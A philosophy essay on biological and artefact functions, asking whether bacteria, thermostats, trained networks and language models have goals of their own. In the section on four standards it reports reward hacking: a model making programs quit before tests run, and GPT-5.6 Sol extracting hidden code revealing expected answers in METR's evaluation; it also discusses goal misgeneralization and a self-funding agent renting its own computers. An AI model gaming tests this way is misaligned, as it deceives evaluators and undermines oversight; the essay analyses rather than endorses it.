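A person sets a thermostat's goal by turning a dial, but no one does this for a bacterium. Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that cybernetics adopted an "artifact model" of purpose, which casts doubt on the distinction between things whose purposes come from outside and organisms, whose purposes seem to be their own.

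### Guidance from a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea think that guidance always comes from outside the thing guided. On their view, a goal-directed thing sits within a larger physical structure, a field, which steers it. For example, sea turtles return to the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field, which directs them back wherever they drift. The brain matters too, but Babcock and McShea call the field the turtle's only source of information about the right course.

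Dung beetles are a less obvious example. After collecting a ball of dung, a beetle has to get away from the pile before others steal the ball, without accidentally circling back. Researchers put small shields on beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky. These beetles lost their way, while beetles that could see the Milky Way rolled their dung in straight lines. Someone who studied only the beetle's nerves and muscles would miss that the Milky Way was guiding it.

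A field can also be inside an organism, as long as it is outside the part it guides. Researchers have cut the head and tail off a flatworm and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, causing it to grow a head at each end. When they cut it again, it grew two heads again, although its genes hadn't changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field helps direct how the worm's tissues grow. In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), they measure an organism's degree of agency by the number and depth of the fields inside it.

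Babcock and McShea's theory applies very widely. It counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed, though only minimally. It also counts the mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic as a field. They weigh about 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak, and they steer caribou towards places with fewer mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea answer the objection that "field" is too broad to be useful by saying that it is no broader than "mechanism", which nobody considers useless. They add that, under their theory, researchers should look for a large external structure whenever they see goal-directed behaviour.

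García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that this view makes too many physical processes goal-directed. He separates terminal processes, which end in greater disorder, from targeted ones, which use the same tendencies toward disorder to stay away from equilibrium. For example, a rolling ball comes to rest when it has lost its energy, while a living cell uses energy to avoid coming to rest. He adds that organisms produce their own sources of guidance, so they are part of what they aim at.

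Babcock and McShea can accept this distinction and treat it as one of degree. Two turtles from different beaches are harder for them to explain. Both swim in the same magnetic field, but each heads for its own beach. A turtle can use the field to locate itself, but the difference in destination must come from something in the turtles, such as what each learned when it hatched. A beetle's straight line away from the dung pile also depends on how the beetle uses the Milky Way, since nothing in the galaxy makes leaving the pile a goal. So a field can explain how an animal stays on course without explaining why that course is the right one for it.

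### Meeting a standard and applying one

A car rolling down a hill at 45 kilometres an hour meets a speed limit of 50, but a driver who looks at her speedometer and brakes is applying the limit. Most of what the feedback and field accounts describe could meet the standard of the organism's own good without the organism applying that standard. A cell, for example, may do what it needs to do to survive without anything in it registering whether it is doing so.

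In the simplest version of Barandiaran and Egbert's cell, chemistry alone determines whether the cell recovers or dies, and no part of the cell detects that it is at risk of dying.

Ezequiel Di Paolo made a similar point in 2005 about autopoiesis, the theory that living things are systems that produce themselves. Self-production either continues or stops, so by itself it doesn't let a living cell distinguish better conditions from worse ones. He therefore added adaptivity to the theory. An adaptive organism can tell, at least sometimes, whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its viability, and it acts to reverse any move towards them. Some simulated cells do this crudely by turning when food gets scarcer.

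Organizational theorists have moved in the same direction. Bich (2024) now bases the goals of living things on regulatory control rather than self-production alone. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, agree that regulation matters, but for a different reason. They argue that regulation is a kind of selection, so anyone who thinks selection produces purposes should accept that regulation does too.

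They define selection as a process that promotes some things and suppresses others because of their effects. A gardener who keeps flowers and pulls up weeds is selecting flowers. Selection in this sense requires neither reproduction nor competition. For example, an examiner can select or reject the only candidate for an award. Garson's account wouldn't cover this case, because it requires a population whose members affect one another's chances.

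The bacterium *E. coli* shows how regulation selects behaviour. It can move in only two ways: it swims straight when its flagella turn one way and tumbles when they turn the other. It can't steer towards food, but receptors in its membrane detect whether the concentration of an attractant, such as a nutrient, is rising or falling. If it is rising, proteins inside the cell keep the bacterium swimming. If it is falling, they make the bacterium tumble and set off in a random direction.

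A bacterium can make progress towards food just by swimming for longer when it is heading that way. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second and is equally likely to set off in either direction, but its runs last 2 seconds towards food and 1 second away from it. On average, each pair of runs takes it 40 micrometres forward and 20 back in 3 seconds, so it approaches the food at nearly 7 micrometres a second. It reaches its goal by making random turns, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues contrasted purposeful behaviour with random behaviour.

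According to González de Prado and Saborido, the purpose of a behaviour is to produce whatever effect leads the regulator, a specialised part that controls the rest of the organism, to promote it. The purpose of the bacterium's swimming is therefore to reach higher concentrations of the attractant. This depends on how its regulator works today, not on what happened to its ancestors. A marble in a bowl and rocks that outlast softer ones on a beach have no regulator, so they have no such purposes.

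They describe the resulting standard as modest. A successful murder is good only as a murder, and calling it successful doesn't imply that anyone ought to commit one. In the same way, swimming towards the attractant is good only by the regulator's standard. This avoids inferring what an organism ought to do from what keeps it going, but the standard now has no necessary connection with the organism's survival. González de Prado and Saborido imagine bacteria whose receptors treat a new and harmless-looking substance as an attractant, although it does them no good. If the substance were poisonous, a bacterium that swam towards it would be succeeding by the regulator's standard but failing by Di Paolo's, because it would be heading for the limit of its viability.

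### An internal estimate of fitness

van Hateren (2017), in *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, proposes a more ambitious kind of self-evaluation. Every organism, he conjectures, contains a process X that estimates how fit the organism is. The actual fitness, *f*, is its present tendency to survive and reproduce, which changes as food runs out or an organ fails. The estimate, *x*, depends on what the organism can sense in itself and its surroundings. X would be spread throughout the organism, partly in its ordinary control circuits, and in animals with brains, the senses and nervous system would do much of the work.

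The estimate has one main effect. When *x* is low, the organism's behaviour varies more at random, roughly in proportion to 1/*x*. One cycle in a bacterium might go like this:

1. Food becomes scarce, and *f* falls because the bacterium is now more likely to starve.
2. Its sensors register less glucose outside and smaller reserves inside, and *x* falls from 2 to 0.5.
3. Since 1/*x* has risen from 0.5 to 2, random variation in its behaviour is four times as great.
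4. One of the new behaviours happens to bring it to food, so *f* rises, and *x* rises with it.
5. Variation falls again, and the bacterium keeps doing roughly what it was doing when things improved.

Many bacteria would die before reaching the fourth step. A bacterium also has reliable responses to familiar problems, such as switching from glucose to lactose, and these don't need random variation. The cycle is for problems that neither evolution nor learning has solved. Van Hateren thinks a similar cycle works over generations, with mutation in place of changes in behaviour.

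He tested the idea in computer simulations. Populations that varied more when *x* was low did better than populations that always varied by the same amount, even though he had set that amount at the best fixed level. Most random changes fail, but the few organisms that find a good one can multiply fast enough to make up for the losses. The simulations show that such a mechanism could evolve if organisms had a usable estimate of their fitness, but not that any organism has one.

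Van Hateren says that X is a theoretical conjecture without direct evidence. He cites circumstantial support, such as *E. coli*'s tumbling and the rise in mutation rates in cells under stress, but admits there may be other explanations. The obvious one for *E. coli* is that it responds to a few chemicals. A better test would be to damage a bacterium in a way unrelated to food and see whether its behaviour became more variable in general. He expects any proper test to require a model of a whole, very simple organism.

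If X exists, van Hateren can use it to define functions. A part has a function if X monitors its performance, and the function is whatever X evaluates as good for the organism. A malformed heart still has the function of pumping because X still monitors the circulation. The accidental double has the same X as the person it resembles, so its heart has a function from the start. Winning could find no single system in a mammal that measures the heart's overall performance. Van Hateren's account requires such a system, though it may be spread throughout the body.

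Van Hateren also claims that the relation between *x* and *f* is itself a cause, in addition to the molecules that make up X. His reason is that X helps an organism only if *x* roughly matches *f*. But a thermostat works only if the bend in its metal strip roughly matches the temperature of the room, and the metal, the switch and the current seem to be the only causes there. He would reply that only evolved organisms refer to anything in the relevant sense, but he still needs to explain why a match between two quantities should be an extra cause in a bacterium and not in a thermostat. His theory of self-evaluation could be right without this claim.

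### A bacterium and a thermostat

The accounts mostly agree about the bacterium and disagree about the thermostat:

| Account | Bacterium swimming towards food | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Has a goal | Has a goal |
| Nagel | Has a goal | Has a goal |
| Field | The chemical gradient guides it | Presumably has a goal to a slight degree, with the air of the room as its field |
| Targeted processes | Keeps itself away from equilibrium | Keeps the room away from equilibrium, but not itself |
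| Adaptivity | Avoids the limits of its own viability | Has no viability to protect |
| Self-regulation | A regulator promotes some of its movements | Controls a heater, but isn't part of a self-maintaining system |
| Fitness estimate | Has a goal if X exists | Has neither *f* nor X |

The thermostat fails the later tests because it has nothing at stake. It will go on existing whether the room is at 20 °C or 10 °C. It does apply a standard, comparing the temperature with a setting at least as clearly as a bacterium compares two concentrations of sugar. It also promotes and suppresses the heater's activity because of that activity's effects, which is what González de Prado and Saborido mean by selection. Their account excludes the thermostat only because they limit biological regulation to systems that maintain themselves.

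But it is hard to say exactly what in an organism has something at stake. García-Valdecasas argued in an earlier paper, *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), that organizational theories can't pick out the ultimate beneficiary of a living system's activity. Regulation doesn't identify the beneficiary either, since a cell that destroys itself in response to a virus is tightly regulated, but the body is what benefits.

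### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the thermostat's strip warps with age, so that the dial is set to 20 degrees but the room stays at 17. The feedback account implies that the thermostat's goal is now 17 and that it is succeeding. The owner will say that the thermostat is off by 3 degrees, because she compares the room with the dial.

An organism's estimate can go wrong in a similar way. When a bacterium swims into a poison that triggers its receptors for food, *x* rises while *f* falls. Its behaviour becomes less variable just when it needs to change, so the mistake helps keep it in danger. Van Hateren's own example is a polar bear in a tropical zoo. Thick fur still counts positively in its X because retaining heat was important where polar bears evolved, but the fur now lowers its fitness.

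González de Prado and Saborido accept that a regulator can't fail by the standard it sets. In a complicated organism, a second regulator may control the first and so provide a standard for it. But the second then needs a third, and the regulator at the top has no other regulator to provide its standard. The bacterium may have no internal mechanism for detecting that its receptors are responding wrongly to the poison.

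Van Hateren has a further standard, because *x* is wrong when it doesn't match *f*. The organism doesn't apply this standard, since it has access only to *x*. Natural selection tends to remove organisms with bad estimates over generations, but that doesn't help the bacterium in the poison. So even in the theory that gives organisms the most elaborate self-evaluation, the standard for judging that evaluation is outside it, in the organism's actual chances of surviving and reproducing.

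It is also unclear why *f* is the right thing to compare *x* with. In the poisoned bacterium, *x* tracks fitness poorly but tracks the receptors' response very well. We could call it an accurate measure of that response, just as we could call the warped thermostat an accurate device for keeping rooms at 17 °C. One reason to prefer fitness is that X spread among the bacterium's ancestors by tracking their fitness. But van Hateren says that functions depend only on X's present structure, which is how he gives functions to the accidental double. If an accidental double of a polar bear appeared in the tropics, he couldn't appeal to ancestry to explain why its *x* was a mistaken estimate of fitness rather than an accurate measure of something else.

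## Functions of designed and trained machines

The owner of a warped thermostat can judge it by its dial because the manufacturer built it to follow the dial. Neander holds that an artefact gets its function as soon as someone designs it or chooses it for some effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on artefacts, this view only requires the designer to believe or hope that the artefact will have that effect. If a woman hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe, the heel has the function of hammering.

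The functions of designed objects are observer-relative, and few philosophers object to this in the case of a hammer. But people may want different things from the same object. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give the example of aspirin, which people take in occasional large doses for pain and in small daily doses to prevent blood clots. Suppose a faulty batch relieves pain but has no effect on clotting. Whether the tablets work then depends on whether someone is taking them for a headache or for heart disease.

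Houkes and Vermaas analyse artefacts through use plans, the series of actions by which someone handles an object to reach a goal. They count a use as proper if society has institutionalised the plan behind it, usually because recognised designers drew up the plan and passed it on. If a man snaps the tip of a screwdriver while opening a paint tin, he will say that the tool failed, and the manufacturer will say that it was never supposed to open tins. Many warranties cover only damage that occurs in proper use. Houkes and Vermaas would also side with the manufacturer, because of its social standing. A user's plan can acquire the same standing later, as daily aspirin did when it gained official approval alongside the drug's original use.

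### The first zipper

Some artefacts also have histories that resemble natural selection. Prehistoric hunters probably kept copying certain stone points because weapons tipped with them killed animals. One might therefore hope to explain the functions of artefacts by selection alone, without mentioning anyone's intentions.

Houkes and Vermaas argue that no existing theory of this kind works for artefacts. The best-known difficulty is innovation. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* uses the example of Gideon Sundback's first zipper, which already had the function of joining two edges of cloth, though there were no earlier zippers to copy. If it had jammed, it would have had neither a history of success nor a present capacity to do the job, but Sundback could still have said that it wasn't yet doing what it was supposed to do. Millikan can agree, because she gives such a device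 a derived proper function, but she derives it from the designer's intention. Amulets against the evil eye are harder still for a historical theory. People have copied them for centuries, but never because an earlier one succeeded.

Intentions don't explain everything either. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity although nobody put it up for that reason, and anthropologists want to call this a function. If any intention is enough to give an object a function, it is also hard to say why a screwdriver used to open tins isn't a tin opener. Beth Preston's *Of marigold beer* (2003), a reply to Vermaas and Houkes, argues that their theory fails the first of their own four requirements for a theory of artefact functions. Artiga combines the two approaches. In his view, an artefact's function is, in paradigm cases, an effect for which people have reproduced artefacts of that type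 and for which someone also designs, makes or uses the particular artefact.

According to Houkes and Vermaas, someone who ascribes a function to an object must believe that it has the relevant capacity and that its use plan works partly because of that capacity. She must also be able to justify these beliefs, and must have communicated the plan or received it from others. A company that sells a chatbot for answering customers' questions can meet these conditions. But nobody drew up a plan for the millions of connections inside the chatbot, which took their present form during training. If those connections have functions, they get them either indirectly from the purpose of the whole chatbot or from training itself.

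### What training does

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose how the network is arranged and how its weights will change, but they don't choose the final values. In supervised learning, the training program already has the correct output for each input, and it repeats these steps:

1. Give the network an input and record its output.
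2. Score the output by how far it is from the correct one.
3. Calculate, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would improve the score.
4. Move every weight a little in the better direction.

A network with a single weight *w* illustrates the process. It multiplies its input by *w*, so if the input is 2 and the correct output is 6, the right value of *w* is 3. The program scores the network by its squared error, which has slope 4(2*w* − 6), and subtracts 0.05 times this slope from *w* at each step.

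| Step | Weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.76 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.75 |

Each step removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3. A real network has many more weights and is trained on many different inputs, but the method is the same. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned this way to sort pictures into 1,000 categories.

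### One network and no rivals

Garson's account requires rivals within a population, but the network in the table had only one weight. The value 1.8 replaced the value 1 without ever competing with it, and the program calculated the improvement without trying out any variants. By Garson's definition this is not selection. It is closer to Hebb's rule, by which a connection between two neurons gets stronger when one often activates the other. Garson denies that Hebb's rule creates new functions on its own, because no connection wins at another's expense. (He offers his theory for biology and not for artefacts, so he needn't take any view of neural networks.)

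A larger network may contain populations of its own. Suppose one part responds to a reliable sign of a panda and another to an unreliable one. Once the first part produces the right label, little error remains to correct, so training does little to strengthen the second. Many training programs also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so the second part tends to weaken. This somewhat resembles competition between synapses.

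Neuroscientists can distinguish competition from mere disuse by comparing the effects of covering one eye and both eyes. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If both eyes are covered, the cells keep their connections to both. The other eye's activity, and not just the covered eye's disuse, therefore causes the loss of connections. An engineer could run a similar test by training a network twice, the second time with the reliable sign blurred out of every picture. If the part that responds to the unreliable sign grew strong only in the second run, the part that responds to the reliable sign had been suppressing its growth in the first.

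Even if the test succeeded, the population would be a small group of parts, not the whole network. Garson measures how closely linked a group is as the proportion of pairs whose members affect each other's chances of persisting. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 pairs touch, which gives 0.4. For synapses competing to control one muscle fibre, the figure is close to 1, because only one can win. For a whole region of the hippocampus, it is about 0.08, and Garson doesn't treat the region as a population. By the same reasoning, two parts that could correct the same error might form a population, but all the weights of a large network probably would not.

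Rivals are easier to find in reinforcement learning, where the system tries something and receives a score. In one common method for training language models, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, raising the probability of some answers lowers the total probability of the rest. This resembles learning by trial and error, which Garson accepts as a source of functions.

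In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) does not require a feature to have had rivals in order to have a function. He follows Nicholas Shea in treating learning from feedback as a source of functions alongside natural selection. Although selection acts on populations and learning acts on single systems, in both cases a feature persists because of its effects. For example, the weight in the table stops changing at 3 because that value makes the output correct.

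Butlin accepts, citing Boorse's leaking hose, that persisting because of its effects isn't enough to give something a function. He adds two features of learning that a marble coming to rest in a bowl lacks. Learning can build up complex adaptations that reliably produce an outcome, and every real learning process has its own function, which comes from natural selection or a designer. The second feature seems to rule out the marble, but for a machine it makes the engineers' purposes relevant again. If a weight's function depends partly on what the training program is for, training alone doesn't set the standard for evaluating the weight.

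### Learning for the sake of later reward

Butlin is mainly concerned with the goals of whole systems. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state correlates with some feature of its surroundings. A bird that learns to eat red pellets acts in this sense, but so does the image classifier AlexNet. Pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activity in AlexNet, and training has connected that pattern to the label "panda" because the two are correlated. Yet AlexNet, like a heart pumping blood, does not seem to pursue a goal, so Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

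Reinforcement learning adds two things. The feedback is a score that doesn't specify the correct output, and each output affects the next input. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games in 2015 from the picture on the screen and the points it won. For each action *a* in a state *s*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

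*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

Imagine a game in which a player can take a gem, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or fetch a key, which earns nothing but lets it open a door worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and each adjustment covers half the difference, the estimates change like this:

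| Attempts at each action | Fetch the key | Open the door | Take the gem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 | 0.88 |

After one attempt, the system rates the gem above the key. After two, credit for opening the door has started to pass back to fetching the key, and the system now rates the key higher, although the key has never earned a point. It has learned to fetch the key because of what this makes possible later.

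For Butlin, this sensitivity to instrumental value is what makes a system an agent with a goal. AlexNet can't have it, because its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. He also excludes a system that only learns which of several slot machines pays best, since its choices don't change the situation it faces. He includes a system that learned in the right way and has since stopped learning, because its outputs still result from that earlier learning.

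The most disputable consequence Butlin draws is that a network trained to copy an agent's moves isn't itself an agent. Engineers can record every move that a trained player makes and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. The second network will fetch the key whenever the first does, but its training scored only whether its moves matched the record. The value of the key explains those moves only by explaining how the record came about. Butlin accepts that this case parallels the accidental double. The difference between the two players doesn't matter for predicting their moves, but it does matter for explaining how each came to fetch the key, which is what Butlin's theory is about.

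### Language models with two histories

In 2022 Butlin concluded that basic language models such as GPT-3 are not agents. Such a model learns by predicting the next word in existing text. Its prediction doesn't change the words that follow, so it can't learn to choose a word for its effect on what comes later. In use, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, but its outputs had no such effect during training.

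Developers now usually follow this stage with reinforcement learning, so most current language models have both kinds of history. Butlin mentions an early example, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on people's judgements of its responses. It is unclear how his definition applies to InstructGPT, because that depends on what counts as an output. If a whole response is one output, the training resembles that of the slot machines, because the model answers, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated question. If each word is an output, training can credit earlier words for what they lead to. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of translation systems, which suggests the first reading.

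The difficulty does not arise when developers train a model on longer tasks. The model may run a program, read the error message, change the program and run it again, and receive a score only at the end. Each output changes the next input, and early steps earn credit for later success, just as fetching the key did. By Butlin's definition, a model trained this way is an agent.

A language model needn't be an agent in everything it does. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually, as learning of the right kind comes to explain more of their outputs. A model probably completes a famous line of poetry because it learned to predict text, but it may test a program before handing it in because testing led to higher scores in training. Both kinds of training will have contributed to most outputs, and nobody yet has a good way to measure how much each contributed.

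### Functions from use

Several philosophers have used training histories to say what the states inside a network represent. On their view, as on some accounts of the frog's brain, a state represents whatever it was selected to carry information about, in this case by training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that because AI systems are artefacts, their functions should come from what people use them for now rather than from their training. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its "deployment function", even if it was trained to predict text.

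This account has to extend to a machine's parts. The philosopher Hurshman argued in 2024 that it can't, because engineers have no beliefs about what the parts of an opaque network do. The paper responds with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, and the minerals have the function of forming the plates because the plates help it do so. Similarly, the function of a part of a network is whatever it does that helps the whole system do its job.

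The reply to Hurshman works, but the definition has trouble with malfunction. It gives a part the function of doing F if the part contributes *by* doing F. A part that has stopped doing F no longer contributes this way, so it seems to have lost its function instead of failing at it, which is the result Cummins accepted for hearts. According to the paper, its account avoids this because the whole system is supposed to do its job. That gives a standard for the system, but something else has to connect it to the broken part. If a model's file is damaged, the broken part can be compared with the same part in an intact copy, but no such comparison is possible for a part that has never worked in any copy.

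The dispute over the screwdriver also applies to deployment functions, since on the paper's account designers, deployers and users can all confer them. If one customer uses a model to translate letters and another uses it to detect fraud, the same internal state could represent something different for each.

The paper's strongest argument is that researchers who study the inside of neural networks mostly want to know how well a model will do its present job and how to improve it, and are less interested in what training favoured. That may be true while the model is working, but when it fails in a new situation, they may need to know what training favoured to explain the failure.

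### Four standards for one model

In the classic illustration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it. When the experimenters put the coin in other places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

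Training couldn't distinguish an agent that sought the coin from one that sought the end of the level, because both would have earned exactly the same points. Four standards that agreed throughout training now come apart:

| Standard | What it requires | The agent that runs past the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | Collecting the coin | Fails |
| The training objective | Earning points, which only the coin gives | Fails |
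| The effects that training reinforced | Either collecting the coin or reaching the end | Unclear |
| An evaluator's scoring rule | Whatever the evaluator decides to count | Depends on the rule |

The agent's training doesn't settle whether "reaching the end" belongs in the third row, and so whether the agent succeeded by its own standard, because the coin and the end were in the same place in every training run. Those runs earned points because they ended at the coin, and a run to an empty end would have earned nothing. Someone who follows Millikan could say that the running was for reaching the coin, and that moving the coin took the agent out of the conditions in which running right had worked. Someone who follows Neander could say that the parts that detect the end of the level are working perfectly. The agent's behaviour after training shows what it had become disposed to do, but not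 what that disposition was for.

In CoinRun the training objective matched what the designers wanted, but the agent went wrong on levels unlike those it had trained on. In other cases the objective itself is flawed. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described one in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model to write programs by rewarding it when the programs passed a set of tests. The model learned to make a program quit before all the tests had run, which the system recorded as a pass. The designers wanted working code, but the objective gave full marks for quitting early, so training reinforced the trick. On a selected-effects reading, the trick has the function of obtaining a pass, much as the fruit fly's distorter has the function of spoiling sperm. The designers are also right to call the trick a failure,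 but that judgment relies on their intention.

The fourth standard, an evaluator's scoring rule, can change after training without any change in the model. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR 2026). It was meant to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

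The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Scoring rule for cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

METR usually uses the first rule, but it doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of what the model can do. For example, excluding the cheating leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

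As with Weber's goal states, people's interests determine which row they care about, but the figure in each row doesn't depend on those interests. An employer who wants software written within the rules has reason to count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means might want to count it as success. The choice of rule isn't the only source of uncertainty, because METR's wide intervals show that even under a fixed rule the tasks give only an imprecise estimate.

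When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden answer, it failed by METR's usual rule, and presumably by OpenAI's intention too. It is harder to tell whether it was also doing what its training had reinforced. The model in the 2025 case is known to have been rewarded for cheating during training, but METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol only after training, and thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. The same behaviour could therefore come from a trick that training rewarded or from a general problem-solving skill that the model applied to the test itself. Only a record of what training rewarded could help to decide between these explanations.

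## Whether a machine can have goals of its own

When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden answer, an observer would naturally say that it was trying to pass the test. Some philosophers and biologists think this way of speaking is misleading, because only living things, or things organised much like them, have goals of their own. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if its own activity sets the standard by which it succeeds or fails.
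2. A system's activity sets such a standard only if the system has to maintain itself.
3. Present AI systems don't maintain themselves, because people build, power and repair them.
4. So present AI systems have no goals of their own, and any goals they seem to have are ours.

### Language models and living cells

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, apply this reasoning to language models. They count a system as an autonomous agent only if it meets three conditions:

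- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what the system needs in order to continue makes some things good for it and others bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system, and not its surroundings, is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and enzymes, it needs sugar to do so, and it changes direction when sugar gets scarcer. The third condition excludes things that merely happen to an organism. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement may be good for the patient, but it isn't the patient's action.

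On their view, a language model clearly fails the first two conditions. People keep it running, and producing an answer leaves no trace in its weights. Answering badly doesn't put it at risk of falling apart, and the standards for its answers come from the scores that engineers used in training. It partly fails the third condition, since it does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that developers can make a model less dependent on prompts by letting it write plans, keep notes and use tools. They compare such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions.

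They also point out that a model often fails to detect its own mistakes until someone asks about them. This evidence is weaker now that developers train models to correct their own programs. But their main point is about where the standard for a mistake comes from, not whether the model can detect one.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about every algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer. He argues that an organism's basic goal is to keep making itself and that nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm always acts on behalf of whoever supplied its objective, data and computer. A cell must also work constantly to stay in existence, while a program can sit on a disk indefinitely and then run as well as before.

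Putting the program in a robot wouldn't change this, because someone else would still have to provide the sensors and motors. In a cell, DNA and proteins help produce each other, so the "software" helps make its own "hardware". Jaeger thinks an algorithm would have to do something similar, which would require a new kind of computer and far more adaptable materials. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

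### Goals that nobody chose

The argument's premises imply that a machine's goals are not its own, but they don't support the conclusion that those goals are ours. For example, none of the CoinRun agent's designers wanted it to run past the coin. Jaeger would point out that its training came from outside, but causing a disposition is different from choosing a goal. A teacher who always calls on the first pupil to raise a hand may cause her class to answer without thinking, even though she never wanted them to.

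The gap matters because Jaeger concludes from his argument that an artificial general intelligence is "extremely unlikely" to run free outside its computational environment with aims that conflict with ours. He may have other reasons for thinking so. But if a machine can pursue something that neither it nor its designers chose, we can't safely assume that it will pursue our goals just because it has none of its own.

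The first premise also needs care, because people get many of their goals from others. A woman whose parents steered her into medicine may want to be a doctor as much as one who chose it herself. The bacterium inherited the receptors that make it swim towards sugar. So a goal can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. A defender could answer that whether a goal is the system's own depends on what sustains it now. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive, and the living bacterium keeps its receptors working. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on the second premise.

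### An agent that pays its own way

The third premise describes how people currently run AI systems, so it could become false. For example, a program might earn money by writing software and spend it on renting computers. When its balance runs low, it takes on more work or moves to a cheaper computer. If it stops earning, the owners of the computers stop running it.

This program seems to come close to meeting two of the conditions. Some events threaten its continued operation and it acts to prevent them, and it starts most of its actions itself. There is even something like closure, since the program depends on the computers and its earnings keep them available. (A vending machine's takings may also pay for its repairs, but the machine does nothing different when sales fall.)

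Individuality is the difficult condition. The program pays other people to make its computers, whereas a bacterium makes its own enzymes. Jaeger would therefore exclude the program, because he requires a system to manufacture itself. Barandiaran and Almendros would find it harder to exclude, because they require only that a system produce *or at least sustain* itself. They could say that the program's customers and suppliers sustain it. But a man on dialysis still has goals, even though he depends on a machine to clean his blood and on a company to repair the machine.

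A person's body makes its own cells, while a program can't make its own chips. Jaeger argues that this difference matters for having a goal because a system determines its own behaviour only if it builds the constraints under which it operates. But a program that chooses which computers to rent determines some of those constraints without building any of them.

Being able to store and restart the program doesn't show that it has nothing to maintain, because life can also stop and start again. A clinic can freeze a human embryo for years, and the embryo may resume growing after it thaws.

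In a footnote, Barandiaran mentions but doesn't pursue another possibility, that artefacts might have intrinsic functions as parts of a wider form of life made up of people and their technology, much as a heart has a function in a body. This would give a machine a function but would not give it a goal.

### Whether self-maintenance is needed

The second premise is the most doubtful. As the discussion of organisms showed, the fact that a system would perish unless it did something doesn't imply that it ought to do it. So self-maintenance may not be enough to set a standard, and it may not be necessary either.

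Barandiaran and Almendros don't require a system to have a metabolism in order to have goals of its own. They think that habits can form a self-sustaining network with its own norms. For example, a philosopher struggling to get a sentence right is maintaining an identity that she formed by doing philosophy, not trying to stay alive. She will keep that identity only if she continues to do philosophy.

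A machine could satisfy this premise more easily than it first appears. If a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, nothing the model does can strengthen or weaken its habits. But if engineers let an agent keep learning, so that each successful action makes similar actions more likely while unused connections shrink, some of its habits would last only because it acted on them. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that engineers chose the learning rule, but the philosopher didn't choose how her brain learns either, and they don't count this against her.

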